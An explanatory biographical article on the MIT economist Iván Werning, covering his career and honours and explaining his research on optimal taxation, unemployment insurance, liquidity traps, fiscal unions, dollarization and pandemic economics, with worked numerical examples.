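# Iván Werning: career and economic research, from optimal taxation to robot taxes

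## Who is Iván Werning, and how did his career develop?

Iván Werning (born 1974) is an Argentine economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is a theorist who builds mathematical models of an economy to work out which policies would leave the people in it best off. He became known for his work in optimal taxation, the theory of which taxes best serve a stated social goal when every tax changes how people behave. He later also studied slumps, inflation and international trade. In 2018 he and the trade economist Arnaud Costinot circulated a paper on whether governments should tax robots and imports, which draws on his work on both taxation and trade.

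### From Buenos Aires to MIT

Werning earned his first two degrees in Buenos Aires, a BA in economics at the Universidad de San Andrés and an MA at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. He then had a fellowship from the University of Chicago from 1997 to 2001, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, and won the university's John Lee Prize for macroeconomics in 1998. He received his doctorate there in 2002.

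His thesis dealt with "optimal dynamic taxation", or how to set taxes over many years instead of in a single one. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Un trabajo profundo*, remarked on how distinguished his thesis committee was. Two of its four members, Gary Becker and Robert Lucas, had Nobel prizes. Becker had applied economic analysis to subjects such as crime and the family, and Lucas was known for his work on rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast the future as well as their information allows. The other two were Pierre-André Chiappori and Fernando Alvarez, a graduate of Argentina's Universidad Nacional de La Plata. RePEc Genealogy, a public database of who taught whom in economics, names Alvarez as Werning's adviser. Werning published a short comment with Chiappori in 2002 and a paper on income and the market for social status with Becker and Kevin Murphy in 2005.

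MIT hired him straight from Chicago as an assistant professor in 2002. That year he also became a research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation that issues working papers by its affiliated economists. He spent the autumn of 2005 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which issued two of his papers as staff reports that year. One was on taxes, and the other, written with Robert Shimer, was on unemployment insurance. He visited Harvard in the spring of 2006.

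Werning received tenure in 2007. In 2006 and 2007 he published in *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which ran two of his articles in its August 2007 issue. His subjects ranged from financial crises to unemployment benefits. MIT made him a full professor in 2008, and since 2014 he has held the chair named after Robert Solow, the MIT growth theorist.

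He still held it in 2026, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Iván Werning* page, and RePEc's bibliography, *Iván Werning*, lists three working papers from 2025, two of them on tariffs. He now speaks about Argentina more often. In 2023 he wrote two papers with his doctoral students Tomás Caravello and Pedro Martínez-Bruera on dollarization, the proposal to replace the peso with the US dollar. The three presented the work in a Princeton webinar subtitled "Perils of Dollarization", Markus' Academy's *Argentina at the Crossroads* (2025). One peril, he said on American public radio in a remark that MIT News reproduced, is that a country that dollarizes gives up the power to lower or raise interest rates, and so to soften a recession. In October 2024 he spoke at the Argentine central bank's annual conference in Buenos Aires, on fiscal deficits, monetary policy and inflation.

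### Honours

In 2007 Werning received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which goes to outstanding early-career researchers. The fellowship began in 1955 with physics, chemistry and mathematics and now covers eight fields, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Fellows Database*.

Werning's best-known honour outside economics was his place in The Economist's *International bright young things* (2008), published on 30 December. The magazine asked leading economists to name the best young economists, collected more than 50 names and chose eight, all with doctorates less than ten years old. Werning, Esther Duflo and Amy Finkelstein all worked at MIT. In MIT News' *Three from MIT named among world's top eight young economists* (2009), Ricardo Caballero, the head of the economics department, attributed this to its policy of hiring people at the start of their careers, while rival departments tended to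 recruit established economists.

Werning received more nominations than any other macroeconomist. The Economist called him "an economist's economist" whose early work gave others streamlined proofs to use. The economists it consulted agreed on the three or four young macroeconomists most likely to succeed, but had surprisingly little confidence that they would. One suspected that their work was a moment of beauty and not of truth. The magazine's own explanation was that these theorists had grown up in calm decades and relied on the framework of Frank Ramsey, who asked in the 1920s how much a nation should save. That framework suits steady accumulation but is a poor guide to speculation and collapse, which was an awkward limitation during the financial crisis in the winter of 2008.

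Some of Werning's later work seems to answer the doubts that older economists had in 2008. In 2011 he released a paper on the liquidity trap, a slump in which the central bank cannot cut interest rates far enough to restore demand. In 2014 he won a junior prize in monetary economics and finance from the Banque de France and the Toulouse School of Economics, alongside Ralph Koijen of London Business School. According to the school's *Prizes in monetary economics and finance*, the prize rewards concepts that could eventually help central banks design better policy. It therefore recognised Werning for the kind of economics that those older economists had doubted.

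The year before, the Econometric Society had elected him a Fellow. Candidates must have published exceptional original contributions to economic theory or to the statistical study of economic problems, according to the Australian National University's *2012 Fellow of the Econometric Society*. In September 2014, the International Monetary Fund's magazine named him among 25 economists under 45 whom its readers, other economists and journal editors expected to shape the field. Rollins (2014) described Werning there, in *Generation Next*, as a macroeconomist who aims to improve tax and unemployment insurance policy through theoretical models. His CV mentions neither this list nor The Economist's.

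The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society, elected Werning in April 2015. He was one of 197 new members that year and one of eight from MIT, according to MIT News' *Eight faculty members elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences*. The Academy's *Ivan Werning* entry credits him with streamlined proofs that other thinkers can use, which is almost word for word The Economist's phrase. It also picks out the same two results, on unemployment benefits and on inheritance, so it is hard to count as an independent assessment. The short biography in the Banco Central de la República Argentina's *Jornadas Monetarias y Bancarias 2024* (2024) lists his memberships of the Academy and the Econometric Society but no later honour.

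### Refereeing and students

Werning lists nine journals for which he has refereed papers, including the four named above, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *Journal of Public Economics* and the *Journal of Economic Theory*. He lists no editorships.

Werning's influence as a teacher is easier to trace. He advised Emmanuel Farhi and Veronica Guerrieri, who both finished their doctorates at MIT in 2006, according to RePEc Genealogy. Caballero also advised Farhi. In 2013 Guerrieri won the Carlo Alberto Medal for the best Italian economist under 40, and Farhi won the equivalent French award from *Le Monde* and the Cercle des Économistes, according to the NBER's *2013 Awards and Honors*. Farhi also won the Banque de France–Toulouse junior prize that year, a year before Werning did.

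Stefanie Stantcheva, another of Werning's students, completed her MIT thesis, *Optimal taxation with endogenous wages*, in 2014. Endogenous wages are wages that respond to what workers, firms and governments do. The Economist included her in its next list of eight, a decade after Werning's, as Marginal Revolution's *The Economist picks eight young top economists* (2018) noted. Ludwig Straub was also his student. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Iván Werning* page also lists Adrien Auclert (2015) and Sebastian Di Tella (2013), among others. Doctoral students at MIT commonly have more than one adviser, so none of these careers is Werning's work alone. For example, the library record of Di Tella's *Essays on finance and macroeconomics* (2013) lists both Werning and Daron Acemoglu.

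Several of Werning's students became research partners, and Farhi was by far the most important. The two released their first joint paper in 2005, while Farhi was still a student, and published ten journal articles together between 2007 and 2019, first on taxes and then increasingly on monetary and fiscal policy. Straub co-wrote a paper with Werning on taxing capital. Guerrieri and Straub both worked with him on the economics of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Guerrieri worked with him again on tariffs in 2025. Florian Scheuer, who finished in 2010, co-wrote two papers with him on income taxes, and Dan Cao co-wrote one on saving that appeared in *Econometrica* in 2018. RePEc lists no joint work by Werning and Stantcheva, although her thesis is close to his interests.

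### The problem behind the tax research

Most of Werning's tax papers start from the question of how far a government should go in moving money from rich to poor. The British economist James Mirrlees posed this question and shared the 1996 Nobel prize for his work on it. Redistribution can raise total well-being because a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but taxes on income also give people a reason to earn less.

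If the tax office could see each person's ability, it could simply charge able people a fixed sum, however much they worked, and give the money to the less able. Working less wouldn't reduce the bill, so the tax wouldn't discourage work. In practice, the tax office sees what people earn, not what they could earn. If the tax on high incomes is high enough, an able person may choose to work less, earn what a less able person earns, and pay that person's tax. This is what The Economist meant when it wrote that people can disguise their true worth from the revenue collector.

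The government would ideally tax people according to their ability, but it cannot, so it uses an income tax as an imperfect substitute. Economists call this a second-best situation. Three quantities determine how high the income tax should be.

The marginal tax rate is the share of one more unit of income that a person pays in tax. It can differ a good deal from the average rate, and it is the rate that matters when somebody decides whether to take on an extra shift. The labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in work when the wage changes by one per cent. Welfare weights are how much society values an extra dollar for people at each income level. Researchers can try to measure the elasticity because it describes behaviour, but welfare weights are moral judgements that data cannot settle.

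Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 and pays 40 per cent tax on everything above $50,000, so her tax bill is $20,000. The government considers raising the rate to 46 per cent and giving the extra revenue to poor households.

If she worked as much as before, the change would raise $3,000. But she now keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a ten per cent cut in her after-tax wage. With an elasticity of 0.5, she works five per cent less and earns $95,000. Her tax bill is 46 per cent of $45,000, or $20,700, so the government gains $700 instead of $3,000.

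Her own loss is bigger than that. She has $5,700 less to spend but more free time. She would have kept a little over half of the $5,000 in earnings she gave up, so the time is worth about $2,850 to her, leaving her about $2,850 worse off. The reform therefore takes $2,850 of well-being from her to deliver $700 to the poor. It is worth doing only if the welfare weight on a poor household's dollar is more than about four times the weight on hers.

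The verdict depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Labour supply elasticity | Her new earnings | Change in tax revenue | Her loss | Weight on a poor household's dollar, relative to hers, that justifies the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $98,000 | +$2,080 | $2,940 | above 1.4 |
| 0.5 | $95,000 | +$700 | $2,850 | above 4.1 |
| 1.0 | $90,000 | −$1,600 | $2,700 | none is high enough |

In the last row, the higher rate raises less money. Even someone who cared only about the poor would reject it, because there would be less to give them. So two people can disagree about a tax because they have different values or different beliefs about behaviour, and the theory helps to tell which.

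The example makes two simplifications that matter for Werning's career. It keeps the engineer's hourly wage fixed whatever the government does, an assumption Werning drops in his robot paper with Costinot. It also covers only one year, whereas Werning's early ambition, as The Economist described it, was to put Mirrlees's question into Ramsey's forward-looking setting, where people save, plan and face risks. At 25 the engineer does not know whether she will still be earning $100,000 at 50. A tax that takes more from her in good years and less in bad ones therefore also insures her against bad luck, and the government has to weigh that benefit against the work the tax discourages.

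## What did he find about how governments should tax?

The engineer can prepare for bad years by saving, or she can rely on the tax system to insure her. Much of Werning's early research is about how saving and insurance through taxes interfere with each other.

### Saving for a bad year

This research belongs to new dynamic public finance, the study of optimal taxes over a lifetime when people's future earning power is uncertain and privately known. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werning's (2007) "user's guide" to the field, *New Dynamic Public Finance*, contrasts it with the older Ramsey approach. Ramsey models limit the government to a few taxes, usually flat-rate ones, and rule out charging everyone the same fixed sum, usually with very little explanation. Golosov and colleagues instead follow Mirrlees and let the government use any tax that doesn't require it to know people's ability.

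Their main result on saving is the inverse Euler equation. Peter Diamond and Mirrlees first derived it in 1978, and Golosov, Tsyvinski and Narayana Kocherlakota extended it in 2003 to skills that change in any pattern. So it isn't Werning's discovery, though he later worked on how much it matters:

1/u′(c₁) = (1/βR) × E[1/u′(c₂)]

Here c₁ is what a person consumes today and c₂ is what she consumes tomorrow. Her utility, or satisfaction, from consuming c is u(c). Her marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar, which falls as she gets richer. R is the gross return on saving, so a dollar saved today becomes R dollars tomorrow. β is the weight she gives to satisfaction tomorrow relative to today. E is the average over everything that might happen to her, weighted by probability.

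The derivation starts from the fact that 1/u′(c) is the number of dollars it takes to give her one more unit of utility. Suppose the government gives her slightly more utility tomorrow, by the same amount whether her career goes well or badly, and takes away just enough today to leave her lifetime utility unchanged. She has as much reason to work as before, because the good and bad outcomes have improved equally. Only the government's spending changes. If the switch saves money, the original policy was wasteful, and if it costs money, the opposite switch would save some. Under the best policy neither switch saves money, which is true only when the equation holds.

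Suppose the engineer's utility is logarithmic, so that u′(c) = 1/c, and that βR = 1. The inverse Euler equation then requires her consumption today to equal her average consumption tomorrow. If she consumes 100 today and either 50 or 150 tomorrow, with equal odds, an extra dollar is worth 1/100, or 0.01, to her today. Tomorrow it is worth either 1/50 or 1/150, which averages 0.0133. Left alone, she would therefore save more than the policy allows. To prevent this, the government has to take 25 per cent of her gross return, because 75 per cent of 0.0133 is 0.01.

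That is 25 per cent of the savings as well as the interest. But Golosov and colleagues think of the model's first period as youth up to the age of 45 and the second as everything after it. Spread over 25 years, the implicit tax comes to about 1.1 per cent of her wealth a year.

The government has a reason to discourage saving, because savings weaken the incentive to work. A person who plans to work less later, and to pass for someone less able, will save more now to have something to live on. If saving pays less, that plan is less attractive, and the government can afford to insure everyone more generously.

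A simple 25 per cent tax on savings wouldn't achieve this, because people treat how much to save and how much to work as a single decision. In 2005 Kocherlakota proposed a tax that depends on how the person's career turns out. In the example, the government would take half of the engineer's savings if she ended up consuming 50, and would top them up by half if she ended up consuming 150. The tax averages zero, so it raises no money, but it discourages saving because her savings shrink just when she needs them. A parliament seems unlikely to pass such a law. Golosov and Tsyvinski proposed a more familiar version for disability insurance, in which the government pays benefits only to people whose assets are below a threshold.

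The case for distorting saving disappears if people's skills never change after youth. The proof also requires that people's enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on how much they work. When Golosov and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulations, the best policy sometimes encouraged saving.

Werning contributed more to the results on wages. Using models in which everyone is alike, Robert Barro and others had argued that tax rates on labour should stay constant through good and bad years. Werning proved that this still holds when people differ in ability, provided that they learn their ability early and it doesn't change. Golosov and colleagues found that if people's skills keep changing, the best rates do vary with the economy, and the gap between the rates on different kinds of worker narrows in good times.

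Werning and Farhi (2009), in *Capital Taxation*, reported that a policy of discouraging saving in this way could bring a country sizable gains, but that most of them came from letting people borrow more easily rather than from distorting saving. In the published version, Farhi and Werning (2012), in *Capital Taxation*, allowed for general equilibrium, the changes in wages and interest rates that follow when a whole country changes how much it saves. These changes greatly reduced the gains, which were "relatively small" in their main calculation. They concluded only that taxing capital may be a modest part of insurance over a lifetime, not that such insurance is unimportant. The field has since become more empirical. Golosov and Tsyvinski (2015), in *Policy Implications of Dynamic Public Finance*, described models that economists can match closely to data on individuals, with advice that depends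 on what they measure.

### Saving for one's children

*Progressive Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2010) studies parents who work, consume and leave money to their children. These parents care about their children, so a government that cares only about parents already counts the children's welfare indirectly. Farhi and Werning also counted it directly. One argument for this is that nobody chooses their parents, and being born to poor ones is a risk like any other.

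If the government values children's welfare directly, as well as through their parents' concern for them, every bequest has a benefit that the parent partly ignores. The usual remedy is a subsidy. It should be biggest on small bequests, because an extra dollar matters more to a child who will have little. The marginal tax rate on bequests is therefore progressive: it starts well below zero and rises towards zero as bequests get larger, without becoming positive.

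The switching argument behind the inverse Euler equation works here too, with the parent as "today" and the child as "tomorrow". Take logarithmic utility and βR = 1 again, so that parents left alone would let their child consume as much as they do. The best policy then gives every child what the parent consumes plus a fixed amount, which is the same for all families. If that amount is 10, the policy looks like this:

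| Parent's consumption | Child's consumption | Subsidy on the last dollar of the bequest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 20% |
| 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 200 | 210 | 5% |

The richest parent here consumes four times as much as the poorest parent, while the richest child consumes three and a half times as much as the poorest child. Part of the advantage passes to the next generation, but it shrinks each time.

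If a government gives weight only to the first generation's welfare, the best policy in this kind of model lets inequality among descendants grow without limit. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation*, showed that any positive weight on later generations prevents this. Inequality then settles at a stable level, and no family stays trapped in misery.

Farhi and Werning found that the best policy subsidises bequests. If the government cannot do this, the best schedule has a zero rate up to an exemption level and rising rates above it, which is closer to the estate taxes that countries have. The argument also covers other things that parents give their children, including education, so free schooling could replace part of the subsidy.

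The case for the progressive schedule depends on why some families leave larger bequests than others. In the 2010 model, parents leave more because they earn more. In *Estate Taxation with Altruism Heterogeneity*, Farhi and Werning (2013) studied parents who differ in how much they care about their children. The best policy could then range from a tax to a subsidy, depending on whom the government wanted to favour. Data on bequests alone are therefore not enough to determine the best policy, because a parent may leave a large estate due to a high income or unusually strong concern for their children.

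### Capital in the long run

Werning's most disputed tax result concerns a claim from the mid-1980s, when Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. Their conclusion became one of the best-known results in the theory of taxation, partly because it seemed to hold even for a government that cared only about workers who owned no capital.

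Judd later offered an intuition for it. A tax on the return to saving is a tax on future consumption, and it compounds. If savings earn 4 per cent and the government takes a quarter of that, savers earn 3 per cent. They must then give up about 10 per cent more today for the same consumption in ten years, and 2.6 times as much for the same consumption in a hundred years. Since economists generally see no reason to tax one good ever more heavily than another, a permanent tax on capital looks like a mistake.

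*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from the original models. Both proofs assume that the economy settles down and that certain "multipliers" do too. These multipliers measure how much the government would gain if a constraint on it were slightly looser. But if they settle down, the government and private savers must value the future relative to the present in the same way, so the government has no reason to interfere with saving. The proofs therefore come close to assuming their conclusion.

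Judd's model has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who live off their wealth. The government taxes the capitalists and gives the money to the workers. The outcome depends on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. Economists measure this by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people raise future consumption relative to present consumption when the return on saving goes up by one per cent.

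If the government announces that it will raise the tax on capital many years from now, capitalists have a reason to spend more today, because saving will pay less, and a reason to spend less, because they will be poorer. If their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below one, the second effect is larger, and they save more until the tax arrives. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue in the meantime, which benefits workers. So a government that wants to help workers should keep promising higher taxes later, and the best tax rises over time. If the elasticity is above one, capitalists save more when they are promised lower taxes instead, and the best tax falls towards zero.

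In Straub and Werning's main example, with an elasticity of 0.8, the best tax climbs for about 200 years to roughly 85 per cent of wealth per year. At an elasticity of exactly one, it settles at 5 per cent of wealth, or about half of the yearly return. Above one, it goes to zero, but this can take centuries, and it takes longer the closer the elasticity is to one. In all the cases near one, the best tax heads towards about 5 per cent during the first 20 or 30 years, so it makes little difference to anyone living today which side of one the elasticity is on.

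In the high-tax outcome, capital eventually shrinks to the lowest level the economy can sustain, and the workers, the only people this government cares about, consume almost nothing. This is optimal only because the government discounts the distant future heavily. Straub and Werning suspect that a cap on the tax rate would prevent this outcome and that the tax would stay at the cap.

Chamley's model already has such a cap, at 100 per cent of the return. All households in it are alike, and the government can borrow. Chamley thought the tax would stay at the cap for a while and then drop to zero, and called the idea that it might stay at the cap forever "absurd". Straub and Werning proved that it can if the elasticity is below one and the government starts with enough debt. A heavily indebted government needs high taxes on labour. Taxing capital lets it lower them, but because the rate is capped,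 it can only tax capital more by taxing it for longer. The government in this case could manage without a permanent tax but does better with one.

Straub and Werning wanted to show that the zero-tax result was less conclusive than many had thought. They noted that economists consider an elasticity below one the most plausible, but they did not argue that either model is realistic or that real governments should tax capital forever.

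V. V. Chari, who had co-written a well-known defence of the zero-tax result, raised an early objection in *Discussion of Straub & Werning's Positive Long Run Capital Taxation* (2015). He warned that readers might take Straub and Werning's paper to mean that the capital taxes of today's rich countries are optimal. *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited* (Chari, Nicolini and Teles, 2018) gave a fuller reply. In its model, the government can choose from a wider range of taxes, including taxes on consumption and dividends, but must keep earlier promises about the value of people's wealth. Under these conditions, and with the preferences that macroeconomists usually assume, the government should not tax capital at all.

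Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, explain why the two sides disagree. At the start of the model, people already own wealth, and seizing it would be an ideal tax because nobody can go back and save less. Chamley, Judd, and Straub and Werning all assume the government cannot seize it openly, so the government takes it indirectly, through high taxes on future returns. Barro and Chari call this the "period-zero problem", since the economist's choice of starting date is arbitrary. If the government must also protect what existing wealth is worth to its owners, it cannot take that wealth indirectly either, and the tax on capital is zero in every period.

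Barro and Chari do not dispute Straub and Werning's proof, but they argue that a government which can bind itself for all future time should also be bound by its past. This seems a fair criticism of the model, but their alternative requires governments to keep promises about wealth, and they suggest only that reputation might make governments do so. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, dismisses both answers that economists have drawn from Judd's model, tracing them to an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that is "of little consequence for actual tax policy".

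### Testing an income tax

All of these results depend on whom the government wants to help. In *Pareto Efficient Income Taxation*, Werning (2007) looked for advice that people with different values could accept. An income tax is Pareto efficient if no change to it would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Struyven (2012), in MIT course notes with the same title, gives an equivalent condition: no other tax schedule could raise more revenue while leaving everyone at least as well off. If one did, the government could hand out the extra money.

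Suppose everyone faces a marginal tax rate of 40 per cent. The government then lowers the rate to 39.9 per cent on income between $90,000 and $100,000, and raises it to 40.1 per cent on income between $100,000 and $110,000. Nobody pays more tax at any given income. A person earning $100,000 pays $10 less, others earning between $90,000 and $110,000 pay about $5 less on average, and everyone else pays the same as before.

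But people in the range also change how much they work. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.5, those in the lower half earn about $79 more, because they keep more of each extra dollar, and pay about $32 in tax on the extra earnings. After the $5 tax cut, the government gains around $27 on each of them. Those in the upper half earn about $88 less, and the government loses around $40 on each. If people in the lower half outnumber those in the upper half by more than three to two, the change raises money and hurts nobody, which means the original tax was inefficient.

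Werning's general rule is therefore that marginal rates should be low where the number of people falls quickly as income rises. An older result, that the marginal rate on the highest earner should be zero, is the extreme case of this rule, because nobody earns more than the top earner.

The same calculation can be used to infer the welfare weights behind a tax. If equal numbers of people are in each half, the change costs the government about $1.30 for every dollar it gives them. A government that has deliberately chosen the 40 per cent rate must therefore value a dollar in their hands at about $1.30 of public money. If the lower half outnumbers the upper by six to five, the implied weight is around 0.7. At a ratio of three to two the weight is zero, and at higher ratios it is negative, which means the tax makes sense only to someone who wants these people to be worse off.

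Werning used the test to examine flat taxes, to put a ceiling on the top rate, and to judge tax systems that ignore observable traits of taxpayers. He acknowledges that although many tax schedules fail the test, many others pass. It can therefore rule out bad taxes, but a government still needs welfare weights to choose the best one. He and Costinot later used the idea in their work on robots.

### Superstars

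The test depends on an accurate elasticity, and Scheuer and Werning (2017) found a reason to think that economists may understate it for top earners. In some occupations, small differences in talent lead to huge differences in pay, because the best people work with the biggest firms or audiences. *The Taxation of Superstars* found that, for any given distribution of earnings, this effect justifies lower taxes, even though so much of a superstar's income seems to come from being slightly ahead.

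In a superstar market, pay rises ever more steeply with performance, so a tax cut that leads a superstar to perform a little better raises her earnings by a lot. Common estimates of how earnings respond to taxes miss some of this effect, and economists need to adjust them upwards. The optimal marginal tax rate is lower when earnings respond more strongly.

Scheuer and Werning also asked whether the top tax rate should change when technology creates superstars where there were none. Inequality rises, which by itself would justify higher taxes at the top, but earnings also respond more to taxes. The two effects cancel, so the best top rate stays the same. Scheuer and Slemrod (2020) later stressed in *Taxation and the Superrich* that governments have some control over these responses. The rich have less scope to react to a high rate when the law leaves fewer kinds of income untaxed and the authorities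 enforce it well.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment benefits raise the same conflict between insurance and incentives. Generous benefits protect people who lose their jobs but also give them less reason to take a new one. A government would seem to need a full model of how people search for work, save and cope with risk before it could set the level well.

Shimer and Werning (2006) found in *Reservation Wages and Unemployment Insurance*, published the following year, that a worker's welfare can be measured by her reservation wage minus the tax that pays for unemployment benefits. The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which she would take a job. At that wage she is indifferent between working and staying unemployed, so it shows how well off she is without a job. Economists call such a number a sufficient statistic, a measurable quantity that is enough to compute the best policy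 without modelling the whole economy.

Suppose higher benefits raise the lowest wage an unemployed worker will accept, her reservation wage, by $5 a week, and paying for them adds $2 a week to her taxes once she has a job. She is better off, so benefits should rise. If the added tax were $6, benefits should fall. Some existing estimates implied that the United States would gain significantly from higher benefits, but Shimer and Werning thought economists knew too little about reservation wages to be confident.

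In *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed* (2008), Shimer and Werning studied how benefits should change the longer a person is out of work. They found that a constant benefit is best or very nearly best if unemployed people can save and borrow freely. Many economists had argued for benefits that fall over time to push people back to work. Shimer and Werning instead treated a shortage of cash as a separate problem, which a government can solve with loans, and used benefits only to insure people against a long search.

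## What has he contributed on slumps, inflation and trade?

Werning's macroeconomic papers study economies where people may work less because their employers have too few customers. This never happens in his tax models, in which people may work less because a tax discourages them. Most of the macroeconomic papers use New Keynesian models, in which firms and workers change their prices and wages only occasionally. When spending falls, prices don't drop fast enough to keep everyone in work, so output falls.

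### Promising a boom

A central bank normally responds to a slump by cutting its interest rate to encourage people to spend rather than save. In a liquidity trap, even a rate of zero is too high. In *Managing a Liquidity Trap*, Werning (2012) measured the problem by the natural rate of interest, the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) at which the economy would produce as much as it efficiently can. If the natural rate is −4 per cent and prices are steady, a zero rate is four percentage points too high.

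A longer trap does more damage because people keep putting off spending. Under standard assumptions, a four-point gap lasting two years means output starts at least 8 per cent too low. Falling prices make this worse by raising the real interest rate. Werning therefore reached the odd result that, if the central bank makes no promises, the slump is deeper when prices are more flexible.

The remedy is a promise to keep the interest rate at zero for a while after the trap ends. Suppose prices never change, and the natural rate is −4 per cent for two years and 4 per cent from then on. Today's gap between actual and efficient output is then the sum of the natural rate from now until the central bank raises its rate above zero. If it does so as soon as the trap ends, output starts 8 per cent too low. If it waits another ten months, those months add about 3.3 points to the sum, and output starts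 only 4.7 per cent too low. But output is then 3.3 per cent too high when the trap ends, and takes ten months to fall back to its efficient level.

The best delay in this example is about ten months. Werning assumed that harm grows with the square of the gap, so a small boom does little harm compared with what it prevents during a deep slump. In his own numerical example, where prices can move, the promise cuts the initial shortfall from about 11 per cent to just under 4. He chose those numbers for illustration and did not fit them to a real economy.

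Paul Krugman had argued in 1998 that a central bank in a trap should promise inflation, and Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford had later found in simulations that rates should stay at zero for longer. Werning proved Eggertsson and Woodford's result and showed that it doesn't depend on inflation. A promise to keep rates at zero for longer works even if prices can't change at all, because people who expect good times save less now. But once the trap is over, the central bank would rather raise its rate and avoid the boom, and if people foresee this, they won't believe the promise. According to *For macroeconomists*, a 2013 post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, Werning's paper clarified what economists already knew and did not overturn it.

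Werning also split government spending in a slump into two parts. "Opportunistic" spending is whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A bridge, for example, is more likely to pass when workers are idle, because building it then costs society less. "Stimulus" spending is anything beyond that, done for its effect on the rest of the economy. If the central bank can make and keep the best promise, total government spending should start above its normal level and later fall below it, but none of the initial increase is stimulus. In some cases the government never needs stimulus spending.

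If the central bank cannot commit to future policy, there is a case for government spending as stimulus, and that spending should grow as the liquidity trap goes on. Firms set prices with the future in mind, so spending near the end of the trap also holds up prices earlier. The model leaves out investment, unemployment and the harm done by taxes, which all matter when a government decides how much to spend.

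### Debt and insurance

A household that borrows during a boom may have to repay during a slump. Suppose borrowers would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and savers only 30. Each dollar of repayment then cuts total spending by 60 cents, and the people who lose those sales cut their own spending too. A central bank could normally offset this by lowering its interest rate, but not if the rate is already zero or the bank has to defend a fixed exchange rate. Borrowers don't take the lost sales into account, because one household's debt has no noticeable effect on total demand.

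Farhi and Werning (2016), in *A Theory of Macroprudential Policies in the Presence of Nominal Rigidities*, concluded that governments should restrain borrowing before a slump, for example by limiting mortgages relative to the value of the house or the borrower's income. Economists call such rules macroprudential when they protect the economy as a whole. Earlier theories justified them by flaws in financial markets, but in Farhi and Werning's main model people borrow too much even when financial markets work perfectly. The right tax on a loan depends mainly on how much of an extra dollar each group spends and how depressed the industries it buys from are. These are sufficient statistics, like the reservation wage in Werning's work on unemployment.

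The same argument applies to money that crosses borders. A country with a fixed exchange rate cannot set its own interest rate, so Farhi and Werning recommended taxing capital inflows during booms and outflows during recessions.

In *Fiscal Unions* (2017), Farhi and Werning turned from borrowing to insurance. Suppose tourism collapses in one member of a currency union such as the eurozone. The country can't devalue its currency or cut interest rates, because it shares both with the other members. If a hotel worker has insurance that pays her €100, she can keep spending, and the €60 she spends on local haircuts and restaurant meals helps keep her neighbours in work. But when she decides how much insurance to buy, she considers only the benefit to herself, so she buys too little.

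Private markets would therefore provide too little protection even if people could insure against every national misfortune. In reality, such markets are incomplete or don't exist, which strengthens the case for governments to agree in advance on transfers to members in trouble. The transfers do the most good when a shock hits only one country, when it lasts, and when people buy mainly domestic goods. A country with its own currency and a well-run central bank doesn't need this extra insurance.

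Kehoe and Pastorino (2017), in *Financial Markets and Fiscal Unions*, concluded the opposite, that a union with sophisticated financial markets doesn't need a central authority to insure its members. The disagreement is over what national governments can do. Farhi and Werning pointed out that Kehoe and Pastorino let each country adjust its taxes on domestic goods to every shock, which can replace a flexible exchange rate. They doubted that real governments could use taxes so freely. Their doubt seems reasonable, since parliaments don't usually change sales taxes whenever economic conditions change.

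If Argentina adopted the dollar, it would be in a similar position to the country that lost its tourists, without the federal transfers that help American states in a recession. Werning's 2023 papers with Caravello and Martínez-Bruera, *Dollarization Dynamics* and *Chronicle of a Dollarization Foretold*, appeared while Javier Milei was campaigning for the presidency on a promise to dollarize. They deal with the transition, when the immediate problem is a shortage of dollars. A country that lacks dollars must earn them by selling more abroad than it buys, so its people consume less for a time. The announcement itself can also push up prices, because people who expect to exchange their pesos at a poor rate will try to get rid of them early.

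### Closing part of the economy

In March 2020, Werning, Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and Straub released a paper on whether the pandemic called for measures to support demand. Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, worked out when closing one part of the economy would also destroy jobs in the part that stayed open. The usual case against such measures treats the economy as if it made a single product. On that view, if restaurants cannot open safely, the economy can produce less, and encouraging people to spend would only raise prices.

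Someone who can no longer eat out may spend the money on a new sofa or save it until restaurants reopen. Furniture makers get busier if enough people buy sofas, but they lose sales too if enough people wait, because spending now has become less attractive. When everyone shares the loss of income equally, demand in the open sector falls only if people are more willing to shift spending over time than between products. This condition is written σ > ε, where σ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which also decided the argument about capital taxes, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors.

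In reality, waiters lose their income and accountants don't. Waiters who cannot borrow have to stop buying furniture, whatever they would prefer. The share of workers in the open sector who keep their jobs is then

(1 − μφ) × (1 − φ)^((σ − ε)/(ε − 1))

or everyone, if the formula gives more than one. It applies when ε is above one and the central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged. φ is the share of the economy that closes, and μ is the share of people who cannot borrow. If 40 per cent of the economy closes, the formula gives these results:

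| Willingness to wait (σ) | Willingness to switch (ε) | Jobs kept in the open sector if everyone shares the loss | Jobs kept if half of people cannot borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 2 | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 48% |

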